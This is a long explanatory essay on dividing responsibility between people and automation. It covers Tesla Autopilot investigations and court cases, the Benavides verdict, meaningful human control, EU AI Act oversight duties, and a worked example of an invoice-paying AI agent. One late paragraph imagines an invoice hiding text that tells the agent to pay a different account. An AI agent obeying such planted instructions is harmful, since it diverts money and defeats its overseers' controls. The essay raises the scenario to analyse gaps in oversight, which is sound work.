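An experiment would have to vary duty and ability independently to separate the two explanations. Every participant could read about the same attentive driver, who has half a second to respond to a warning and fails. In one version, the driver has agreed to take over whenever the car asks. In the other, the manufacturer has promised that the car will stop safely if the driver does nothing. Half the participants in each group would also learn how few attentive drivers can respond in half a second.

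| Comparison | If people misjudge ability | If people judge an accepted duty |
|---|---|---|
| With the reaction-time information, compared with without it | Less blame | Little change |
| With the manufacturer's promise, compared with the driver's agreement | Little change | Less blame |

Blame might fall in both comparisons, which would suggest that both explanations are partly right. The information could also reduce blame by convincing participants that nobody should have asked the driver to accept that duty. The researchers would therefore need to ask separately whether the driver could have prevented the crash, whether the driver had a duty to do so, and whether that duty was reasonable.

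## Tesla Autopilot: regulators' findings and court verdicts

In the United States, two federal agencies and the courts examine Tesla crashes that occur with Autopilot engaged. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines a crash's probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not assign blame and cannot enforce its recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides whether a vehicle has a safety defect that requires a recall. Courts decide whether a driver committed a crime and who must compensate the victims.

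These bodies can reach different conclusions about the same crash without contradicting one another, because a design can contribute to a crash without being legally defective, and a driver can be guilty of a crime even if a better design would have prevented the harm.

### Probable cause: the NTSB's investigations

The NTSB reached these conclusions about four crashes between 2016 and 2019:

| Crash | Driver | Design | Others |
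|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016: a Model S hit a lorry turning across its path, killing the car's driver | Inattentive because of overreliance on the automation | Contributed by permitting long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance | The lorry driver failed to give way |
| Culver City, California, 2018: a Model S hit a parked fire engine, injuring nobody | Inattentive, overreliant and using the system against guidance | Part of the probable cause, because it permitted disengagement | None |
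| Mountain View, California, 2018: a Model X hit a motorway barrier, killing its driver | Distracted, probably by a phone game, and overreliant | Autopilot steered towards the barrier, and weak driver monitoring contributed | State agencies had left the barrier's crash cushion damaged, which made the injuries worse |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019: a Model 3 hit a lorry crossing its path, killing the car's driver | Inattentive because of overreliance | Contributed by permitting disengagement and use outside the conditions it was designed for | The lorry driver failed to give way, and NHTSA had no method of checking manufacturers' safeguards |

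In each case, the Board cited both the driver's overreliance and a design that allowed it. At Williston, the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. He had the authority to brake at any moment, but a driver who is not watching lacks the ability to respond to a lorry. The Board treated the design as a partial cause of this loss of ability, but did not suggest that the driver no longer had a duty to watch.

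In the Mountain View crash, the automation steered the car into danger, whereas in the other three it failed to respond to something in the way. The Delray Beach findings also concern the regulator, which had not checked whether manufacturers limited their systems to suitable roads.

After Williston, the Board recommended that manufacturers of Level 2 systems restrict their use to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged. The first recommendation would keep the machine's authority within its ability, and the second would help preserve the driver's ability. The Board sent the recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla contends that NHTSA ultimately rejected the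 recommendations.

### Defect: NHTSA's investigation and the recall

NHTSA had also examined the Williston crash, and closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It opened another in 2021 after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and upgraded it in June 2022 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half of them, for example because data were missing, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

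- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard
- 145 in which the car left the road in slippery conditions
- 111 in which the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently disengaged the automatic steering

The first group shows that someone who was watching could often have done the driver's task. The last group resembles the control deficit described earlier, in which the driver believes the automation is still steering. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

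These counts do not show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Judging that would require the number of miles driven with it and a comparison with similar driving without it. The counts may also be too low, because Tesla does not learn of every crash.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use". It described a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning the system did much of the driving but little to keep the driver involved. This is a complaint about eroded ability, because the driver kept every duty of a Level 2 driver while a system that seemed able to manage alone made those duties harder to perform. NHTSA also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests the driver is not in control.

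In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, but did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. It therefore did more to support the driver's ability than to limit the machine's authority.

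NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked. It noted 20 crashes in updated cars, 14 of them frontal collisions or cases of inadvertent disengagement. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. A safeguard is weak protection against inattention if an inattentive driver can switch it off, although the 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed, since it could have prevented many others.

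### Cases that ended with the driver

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a motorway near Los Angeles with Autopilot engaged, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in a Honda Civic. Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

A Tesla engineer had testified that sensors indicated a hand on the wheel, and the car's data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash. So Aziz Riad could have passed the car's check for hands on the wheel without supervising the car. The prosecution concerned his duty as a driver, which he could have met by watching the road and braking. Because he did not contest the charges, no jury considered whether Tesla's design also contributed to the crash, and his conviction does not rule that out.

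Two California civil juries found for Tesla the same year. In April, jurors in Los Angeles awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, who said Autopilot had steered her Model S into a kerb. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself. In October, a Riverside County jury considered the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a motorway and hit a tree. The jury decided nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

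The Hsu jurors reasoned much like participants in the Robyn study, who blamed the driver for neglecting an accepted duty. The Lee verdict reveals less about shared control because it concerned a manufacturing defect, which is an error in making a particular car, and a system built exactly as intended can still be badly designed.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

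The fullest public account of the evidence is an order that Judge Beth Bloom issued in June 2025, before the trial. At that stage, a judge must read disputed evidence in favour of the party opposing the motion, here the victims' side, so Bloom did not decide which account was true. But the two sides agreed on many of the facts.

McGee told the police, "I dropped my phone and looked down". He admitted that if he had been watching, he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on. He had the authority and, until he looked down, the ability to prevent the crash, so he has no excuse under the consistency rule.

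It is harder to say who had control. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, and McGee had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, but the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, it displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. Its cameras and sensors later detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert and no stated cause.

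Tesla and the victims disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic braking. If it had, there was a control deficit over braking, because McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, while the software left control of the speed to him. If it had not, the automation still had authority to brake but did not do so. The message on the display is evidence of notional control, but it could help McGee only if he noticed and understood it.

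The NTSB has since found that a driver overrode Autopilot more completely in Texas, where a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. McGee had pressed it no more than 20%, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. The Texas finding shows that the driver's input determined the car's speed, but not why the driver pressed the pedal. A driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake would have overridden Autopilot without being in control of the car.

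### The evidence on design

The victims' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, identified three main defects in Autopilot's design:

| Alleged defect | Evidence for it | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Tesla's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, and General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system by location | Industry guidance left it to the driver to decide where to use a Level 2 system |
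| The car did too little to keep drivers attentive | McGee had repeatedly regained access after the car locked him out | A manufacturer need not design a system that tolerates every driver error |
| The car neither braked nor warned McGee | It had detected the hazards in time | The systems were designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and no 2019 car could have avoided the crash |

The first alleged defect directly breaches the requirement that authority not exceed ability. Tesla told drivers not to use automatic steering on roads like this one, but let the software operate there. Tesla replied that the driver had the authority to decide. That correctly describes the division of duties in a Level 2 car, but it does not explain why the software should also have been allowed to operate where Tesla considered it unsuitable.

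The second reveals the most about what Tesla knew. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On the final journey, he had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. Moore proposed a week's suspension after three strikeouts. Cummings thought that the suspension introduced by the 2023 recall would "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day.

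Tesla could have changed its software before the crash, and Moore stated that it already had the technology to limit which roads Autopilot could be used on. Both sides accepted that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. That matters for judging McGee, but Tesla made its relevant decisions earlier.

Tesla's strongest evidence concerned the third alleged defect. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo. Bloom excluded his daytime tests at 25 mph because they differed too much from the crash, but admitted his night-time tests at about the speed of McGee's car. The test cars' driver-assistance systems were off, so the comparison was fair only if McGee had overridden Autopilot. If no car of that year could have stopped, it would be unreasonable to expect McGee's to. But the tests have no bearing on the criticism that Tesla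 could have limited where Autopilot worked or monitored McGee better.

For those two defects, the difficulty was proving causation. Without Autopilot, McGee might still have dropped his phone, reached for it and hit the same Tahoe. Moore accepted that this was possible, and Cummings conceded that any claim about what McGee would have done was speculative. She argued that drivers become complacent and take more risks because they expect the car to protect them. Research on supervising automation makes this plausible but cannot establish what McGee would have done that evening. Bloom held that the victims had enough evidence for a jury to decide whether a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, and that they did not have to rule out every other possibility.

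### Warnings and marketing

McGee understood his duty, but he did not necessarily understand the car's limits. He testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. Bloom reasoned that a juror could see McGee as a captain who knew he was ultimately responsible but believed his copilot could step in. As in the Delft experiment, accepting responsibility is poor evidence that a person has what they need to carry it out.

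Tesla pointed to its warnings. The car told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but Bloom found these messages closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention the danger of disobeying them. The manual did warn of injury and death, but McGee had not read it. In Florida, that would normally defeat a claim of inadequate warning. Bloom let the claim go to trial because the victims argued that Tesla's electronic manual was hard to use, so the company might be partly at fault for his not reading it.

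Tesla's publicity also conflicted with the warnings. In one video, the company stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's claims, and he did not think that Musk had influenced his purchase. But he said he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands on the wheel.

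Bloom dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation because Benavides Leon and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. The marketing was still relevant to whether the design was defective, because one of Florida's tests is what an ordinary buyer would expect. Tesla's survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That share is small, but it amounts to many people if a manufacturer sells hundreds of thousands of cars.

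### The verdict and what 33% means

On 1 August 2025, the Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement.

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's 33% share was $42.57 million, which Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the victims separately.

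The 33% decides how much of the compensation Tesla owes. It is easy to read more into it:

- It is not a share of control. The car did the steering, McGee determined the speed, and the two sides disputed who could have braked.
- It is not the probability that a defect caused the crash. The jury had to find causation more likely than not before it could hold Tesla liable at all.
- It is not a measure of causal responsibility. On the measure that Halpern reviews, McGee and Tesla could each have the maximum degree.
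- It does not show how much each alleged defect mattered. One number covers the road restrictions, the driver monitoring, the braking and the warnings.

The percentage of fault assigned to each party also depends on which parties are included. The NTSB named NHTSA's inaction as a contributing factor in the Delray Beach crash, but a jury that divides fault only between a driver and a manufacturer assigns none to the regulator.

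The consistency rule also does not determine whether 33% was the right share for Tesla. Under the rule, Tesla can be responsible for choices within its authority and ability, and McGee for reaching for the phone, but there is no reason to prefer one-third to one-half.

Tesla owes about 74% of the $329 million the jury awarded, which is higher than its percentage of fault because the total includes punitive damages. Those depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and only the compensatory damages are divided according to fault.

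### The dispute on appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the design met or exceeded industry standards. It also argued that evidence about Musk's predictions, other accidents and the handling of the car's data had prejudiced the jury. On the data, Tesla noted that Bloom had earlier rejected the accusation that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But according to Electrek, she sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case.

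In a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby supporting Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other industry groups argue for reversal in an advocacy brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the law requires a product to be reasonably safe, not proof against reckless users. In their view, the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without several others. They say a manufacturer could avoid such claims by offering no driver assistance, and drivers would lose technology that might save lives. They add that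 nobody needs a warning about the danger of running a stop sign while looking for a phone.

The argument about incentives is serious, but it assumes that Autopilot leaves the driver's job unchanged. A Level 2 system turns much of that job into supervision, which people do badly over long periods. A manufacturer that makes this change has a reason to help the driver supervise, which the maker of an ordinary car does not have. Whether liability on this scale would cause more deaths than it prevents is an empirical question, and the brief contains no estimate.

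In the district court, the victims argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, that Tesla did not have to be the only or even the main cause, and that McGee's negligence would relieve Tesla of liability only if it had been extraordinary or bizarre. McGee's 23 strikeouts support the claim that his carelessness was foreseeable. A driver's first lapse might surprise a manufacturer, but Tesla had records of a pattern. Tesla replies that the victims still had to show that a better design would have changed what McGee did, and this remains the weakest part of their case.

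The punitive damages are more vulnerable. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts compare the required recklessness to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a state appeals court refused in February 2025 to allow a claim for punitive damages over the Delray Beach crash. It found that Autopilot was state-of-the-art and that Tesla had given repeated warnings. The NTSB had concluded that Autopilot's design contributed to that crash, but that finding falls far short of establishing recklessness.

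Tesla and its supporters say *Banner* settles the matter, but Bloom distinguished it because that case was at an earlier stage and had less evidence of what Tesla knew, what it could have fixed and what other carmakers had already done. In her view, a jury could find that Tesla had ignored a known danger to develop its product and increase its profits.

The Washington Legal Foundation, another advocacy group, objects to the punitive damages in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That finding does not show that punishing Tesla was wrong, since someone can contribute less than half of a harm and still have acted recklessly. The better objections concern Tesla's conduct and the size of the award.

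Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The two sides disagree about whether to apply this limit before or after reducing the compensation to Tesla's share:

| Basis for the limit | Calculation | Maximum punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| All the victims' losses, as Bloom held | 3 × $129 million | $387 million |
| Tesla's share, as the Chamber argues | 3 × $42.57 million | $127.71 million |
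| Tesla's share, under Tesla's reading of the US Constitution | 1 × $42.57 million | $42.57 million |

The Chamber warns that under Bloom's method a defendant 1% responsible for losses of $1 million would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The opposite method is also odd, because the maximum punitive award for the same reckless conduct by a manufacturer would be lower if the driver were more careless. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to cancel the verdict or apply the three-to-one limit to the punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report.

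### The name "Autopilot" and the 2026 settlements

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" in its marketing was deceptive. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided the suspension.

The decision concerned advertising, so the department did not have to find that the name "Autopilot" had caused any crash. The name affects safety if it leads drivers to overestimate the car's ability and so neglect their own task. It was accurate in the sense a pilot would understand, as a system that needs supervision, but a car buyer may know only that an autopilot flies the plane.

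A federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, also considered the name in a lawsuit over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine on a motorway in February 2023. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Chhabria called the name misleading in May 2025 and allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim to proceed, but dismissed a concealment claim. The ruling did not establish that the driver was deceived or that deception caused the crash.

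Tesla settled the Mendoza case around the start of September 2026, so no jury will decide those questions there. In June, it had settled a case about a pedestrian killed by a car using its more advanced Full Self-Driving system. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, undid a certified class action in which drivers accused Tesla of misleading consumers about self-driving.

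The terms of the Mendoza settlement are confidential. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because even a small chance of another $243 million verdict has a higher expected cost than the settlement. The settlement therefore does not show how a jury would have divided the fault between Mendoza Martinez, who had the duty to watch the road, and Tesla, whose system was driving towards the fire engine.

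## The rule as a requirement for human-AI teams

Like drivers and pilots, office workers who approve an AI system's recommendations can be responsible for decisions that a machine largely makes. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argued that the consistency rule also holds for complex systems in which people and AI work together, such as software that screens job applicants. They took the rule's required order of ability, authority and responsibility from the 2012 framework by Flemisch's group.

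The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many participants wanted people to keep control but disagreed about what kind of control was enough. In *Lost in Translation*, Canellas and Haga (2016) thought the talks had stalled because diplomats lacked a common technical language, and proposed borrowing one from research on function allocation. They suggested using mismatch counts, which Pritchett's group had developed for airline cockpits, to address who answers for what a weapon does. When they compared definitions, they found that two proposed standards of human control would each have outlawed every class of autonomous weapon that the US Department of Defense recognised, because the standards required a human to control the engagement of targets and the department's definitions assigned that control to the weapon.

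Counting mismatches can show where such a disagreement lies but cannot settle it. An autonomous weapon cannot bear responsibility, so a mismatch occurs whenever it performs a function that a person answers for. A limit of zero mismatches would ban automating these functions. Any higher limit would need a separate justification, such as evidence that a commander could notice and stop a mistaken attack. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, describes a dozen years of international efforts to regulate these weapons as "a series of widening circles".

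### The four properties

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely, building on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature. Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand how it works and the moral significance of what it does.

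Engineers cannot easily design systems to meet such abstract conditions, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four more practical properties. One of their examples is a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews by applicants' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

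| Property | What it could mean in hiring |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit limits on where it can work and where it morally ought to, and the AI stays within them | The employer states aims such as reducing discrimination, and considers applicants' interest in how they present themselves |
| People and AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities | Applicants, employer and software attach the same meaning to "teamwork" or "creativity" |
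| People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility | A manager can assess applicants well enough to overrule the scores |
| The AI's actions are explicitly linked to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Records show who chose the pass mark and why |

The third property is the consistency rule. Since only people can be responsible, engineers, designers, operators, users or managers must be responsible for whatever the AI is able and permitted to do. Final authority alone is not enough, because a manager who may reject any recommendation but merely signs them all off is in a similar position to a driver who has lost track of the traffic.

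The signing manager's responsibility, however, depends on whether they were able to judge the scores. If the scores come without explanation and the manager has no time to watch the interviews, the manager lacks that ability, and the rule limits their responsibility. The rule does not excuse a manager who has the time and the recordings but neglects to use them.

The manager's authority may also be narrower than it seems. In the example, the software compiles a list of the applicants who pass. A manager who sees only this list can turn down someone the software scored too highly, but cannot reinstate someone it wrongly rejected. Making this manager responsible for the software's unfair rejections would violate the rule, however carefully they read the list.

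Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but do not claim that they are jointly sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context, so a design team would have to determine this for its own system.

### What the bow-tie model adds

An employee who approves AI output works within limits that other people set, often long before. The bow-tie model by Flemisch and colleagues includes these people. Its diagram has the critical situation at the narrow centre, the events leading up to it on the left, and the consequences on the right. Wider layers surround the person and the machine: connected systems, organisations, societies and the global environment.

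The model separates direct control, which people exercise during the situation, from indirect control, which they exercise beforehand. Rules of engagement are an example of indirect control. Governments and armed forces write them in advance, soldiers learn them or engineers build them into software, and a court may later judge how they were applied. Indirect control becomes less certain with time and complexity, until most people would no longer call it control. The developer of a hiring model may therefore influence a rejection two years later without controlling it.

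Besides ability and authority, Flemisch and colleagues require a minimum of autonomy, because someone whom others influence too strongly is not in control. For example, an employee may have the skill and formal authority to reject an AI system's output but little freedom to do so if the company disciplines anyone who rejects more than 1% of it.

The diagram was presented as a "rough mindmap". It can help a team find people who influenced an outcome, but it does not measure how much influence each person had.

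### A procedure for design teams

A team that applies the rule needs a list of decisions as well as a list of functions. Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, propose identifying "decision points", where a person or machine has a choice of action, and "responsibility points", where they identify the consequences of their decisions. Combining this with the required order gives a procedure with five steps:

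1. List the decisions, including those people make before the system starts and those that arise only when something goes wrong.
2. For each decision, name who performs it and who answers for it, and state whether "answers" means having a duty, taking the blame or paying for the damage.
3. Check that whoever answers may change or stop the decision, and will not be punished for doing so.
4. Test whether they can do this with the workload, information and time they will really have.
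5. Where a check fails, change the task, the powers or the responsibility, and then go through the list again.

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent matches each invoice to an order and prepares the payment. An employee must approve every payment, has a duty to catch mistakes, and takes the blame for any wrong ones that go out. The figures below are invented.

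| Decision | Who performs it | Who answers | Does that person have authority? | Does that person have ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare a payment | Agent | Employee | Yes, the employee can reject it | No, there is too little time to check |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Agent | Employee | No, the employee cannot undo it | No, the change does not appear on the screen |
| Decide how many payments the employee must approve | Manager | Nobody | – | – |

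The agent prepares 400 payments a day, of which 4 are wrong. The employee has five hours for approvals, or 45 seconds per payment. Properly checking the invoice, the order and the bank details takes four minutes per payment, so checking all 400 would take almost 27 hours.

To test the employee's ability, the company mixes known errors into ordinary work and blocks the test payments from going out. The employee catches 30% of the errors in 45 seconds and 90% in four minutes. At the 30% rate, the employee would catch about 1.2 of the 4 wrong payments on a normal day and take the blame for the other 2.8.

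The company can respond in three ways:

| What changes | New arrangement | Wrong payments sent per day | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | The employee checks only new suppliers, changed bank details and large sums. These are 60 payments, including 3 of the 4 wrong ones | 1.3 | The employee for checking the 60 properly, and the manager for letting the other 340 through |
| The powers | The employee may hold back any payment until there is time for a proper check | Less than 0.1, but 325 more payments are left waiting each day | The employee for the checks, and the manager for the delay |
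| The responsibility | The employee still approves 400 payments in 45 seconds each | 2.8 | The employee for doing the short check properly, and the manager for what it misses |

Changing only the responsibility makes the arrangement fairer but no safer, at least until the manager responds by changing something else. Changing only the powers nearly eliminates wrong payments, but unpaid invoices accumulate faster than any company could allow. Changing the task works best here. It cuts wrong payments by more than half, and the checks take four hours, which fits into the employee's day.

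This result depends on the filter continuing to catch three of the four errors. If fraudsters learn that small payments to existing suppliers go through unchecked, the filter will catch fewer. The manager now answers for those 340 payments, so the manager needs to check a sample of them regularly.

The other two rows of the original list also need changes. The company could show the employee every change of bank details and let the employee reverse it, or it could stop letting the agent make such changes. It should also name the manager as responsible for the workload, which the rule permits because the manager has the authority and ability to set it.

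### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains similar requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the duties of providers, the companies that supply such systems. They must enable the people who oversee a system to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it
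- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisations that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

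The Act therefore covers both authority and ability, so a power to override is not enough. But neither article limits what the overseer can be responsible for, so an employer could comply with both and still blame the overseer for every error. The articles also don't expressly require that overseers have enough time, although "support" could include it, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively".

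Compliance may also be easier to document than to achieve. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked who oversees a system point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but showing ability requires a test like the one with planted errors. People can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it, just as knowing the autopilot's logic was often not enough for the pilots in the Toulouse simulator. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, says in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

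Companies cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left the wording of both articles unchanged but postponed them:

| Systems | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
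|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk because they are part of certain regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

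A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring system from early 2027 indefinitely without these duties, as long as its design did not change significantly. The supplier could even keep selling the same model.

The Act has only an indirect effect on aviation, where much of the thinking behind the rule began. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take the requirements of Article 14 into account, but it need not do so for Article 26, which covers the overseer's training and authority.

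The employee who approves payments would probably get little help from either article, because paying invoices is not an obvious high-risk use. The Act's duty on AI literacy already applies to all AI systems, but the 2026 regulation weakened it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Tests with human-AI teams

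Recent experiments provide more evidence about how responsible people feel than about whether the rule improves their work. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), about 300 people rated their own responsibility after a team's moral failure. Those paired with an AI rated themselves 47.8 on average, compared with 40.8 for those paired with another person (*p* = 0.036). The difference is small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Ratings also varied more among people paired with an AI, so some of them may have taken on much more responsibility and others less.

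One possible explanation is that people do not think an AI can be responsible, so they take on some of the responsibility they would have left to a human partner. The higher ratings do not show that these participants had more ability or authority. Like the drivers in the Delft simulator, staff may sincerely accept responsibility for an AI agent's work without being able to check it.

Office workers who supervise AI agents may differ from the participants in these experiments. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) notes that research on human-AI teams has mostly examined mature systems or controlled tasks, leaving open how expectations of oversight form for new kinds of agent. A direct test of the rule would give different groups the same agent with the same errors, and separately vary how long they have to check its work, whether they may stop it, and whether they will be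 blamed for mistakes. The main measure would be the number of errors each group caught.

### When nobody answers

One objection is that an organisation can satisfy the rule by lowering everyone's responsibility. The employee had only 45 seconds, the manager relied on the supplier's accuracy figures, and the supplier had warned that customers must check the output. Each excuse may be reasonable, but together they leave nobody responsible for a wrong payment.

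The inequalities set only upper limits, so a team must also require that someone answer for every decision on the list. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have a similar requirement, that the AI's ability and authority be traced to the responsibilities of people. If the team lowers the employee's responsibility, it must then find someone else with the authority and ability to take it on. This is often the person who decided to use the system, because they could have tested it first, limited it or refused it.

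Sometimes nobody will qualify, for example if the agent works too fast for anyone to check and nobody can predict its errors. The rule and the added requirement then conflict, which gives the company a reason not to use the agent for that task. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people may have to decide that an AI agent is unacceptable in certain contexts. If the possible harm is only financial, the company could instead promise to compensate anyone affected, since it can be liable to pay without having control at the moment of harm.

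Another objection is that matching each person's responsibility to their ability and authority may leave gaps between people. Suppose an invoice contains hidden text that tells the agent to send the money to a different account. The agent's supplier is responsible for how accurately it reads invoices, the IT department for who can log in, and the employee for the payments on the screen. Each of them can do what they are responsible for, but nobody is responsible for testing how the agent handles hidden instructions. The procedure would also miss this gap if the team did not think to list the decision.

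The fourth property is partly a reply to this objection. It requires a "forward link", so that people who make morally significant decisions know they are responsible for them. It also requires a "backward link", so that investigators can identify the human decisions behind any outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge this is difficult when many people and technologies contribute. Records would help an investigator reconstruct how the hidden instruction succeeded, but they would not have given anyone the duty to look for it beforehand.

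A team could find such gaps in advance by using the bow-tie diagram in reverse. The team would put a wrong payment at the centre and work back through everything that could lead to it, instead of starting from job descriptions. The company could also make one person responsible for how the parts fit together, much as Adams's building contractor was for coordinating the whole project. Under the consistency rule, this person would need the authority to change what the supplier, the IT department and the employee do.

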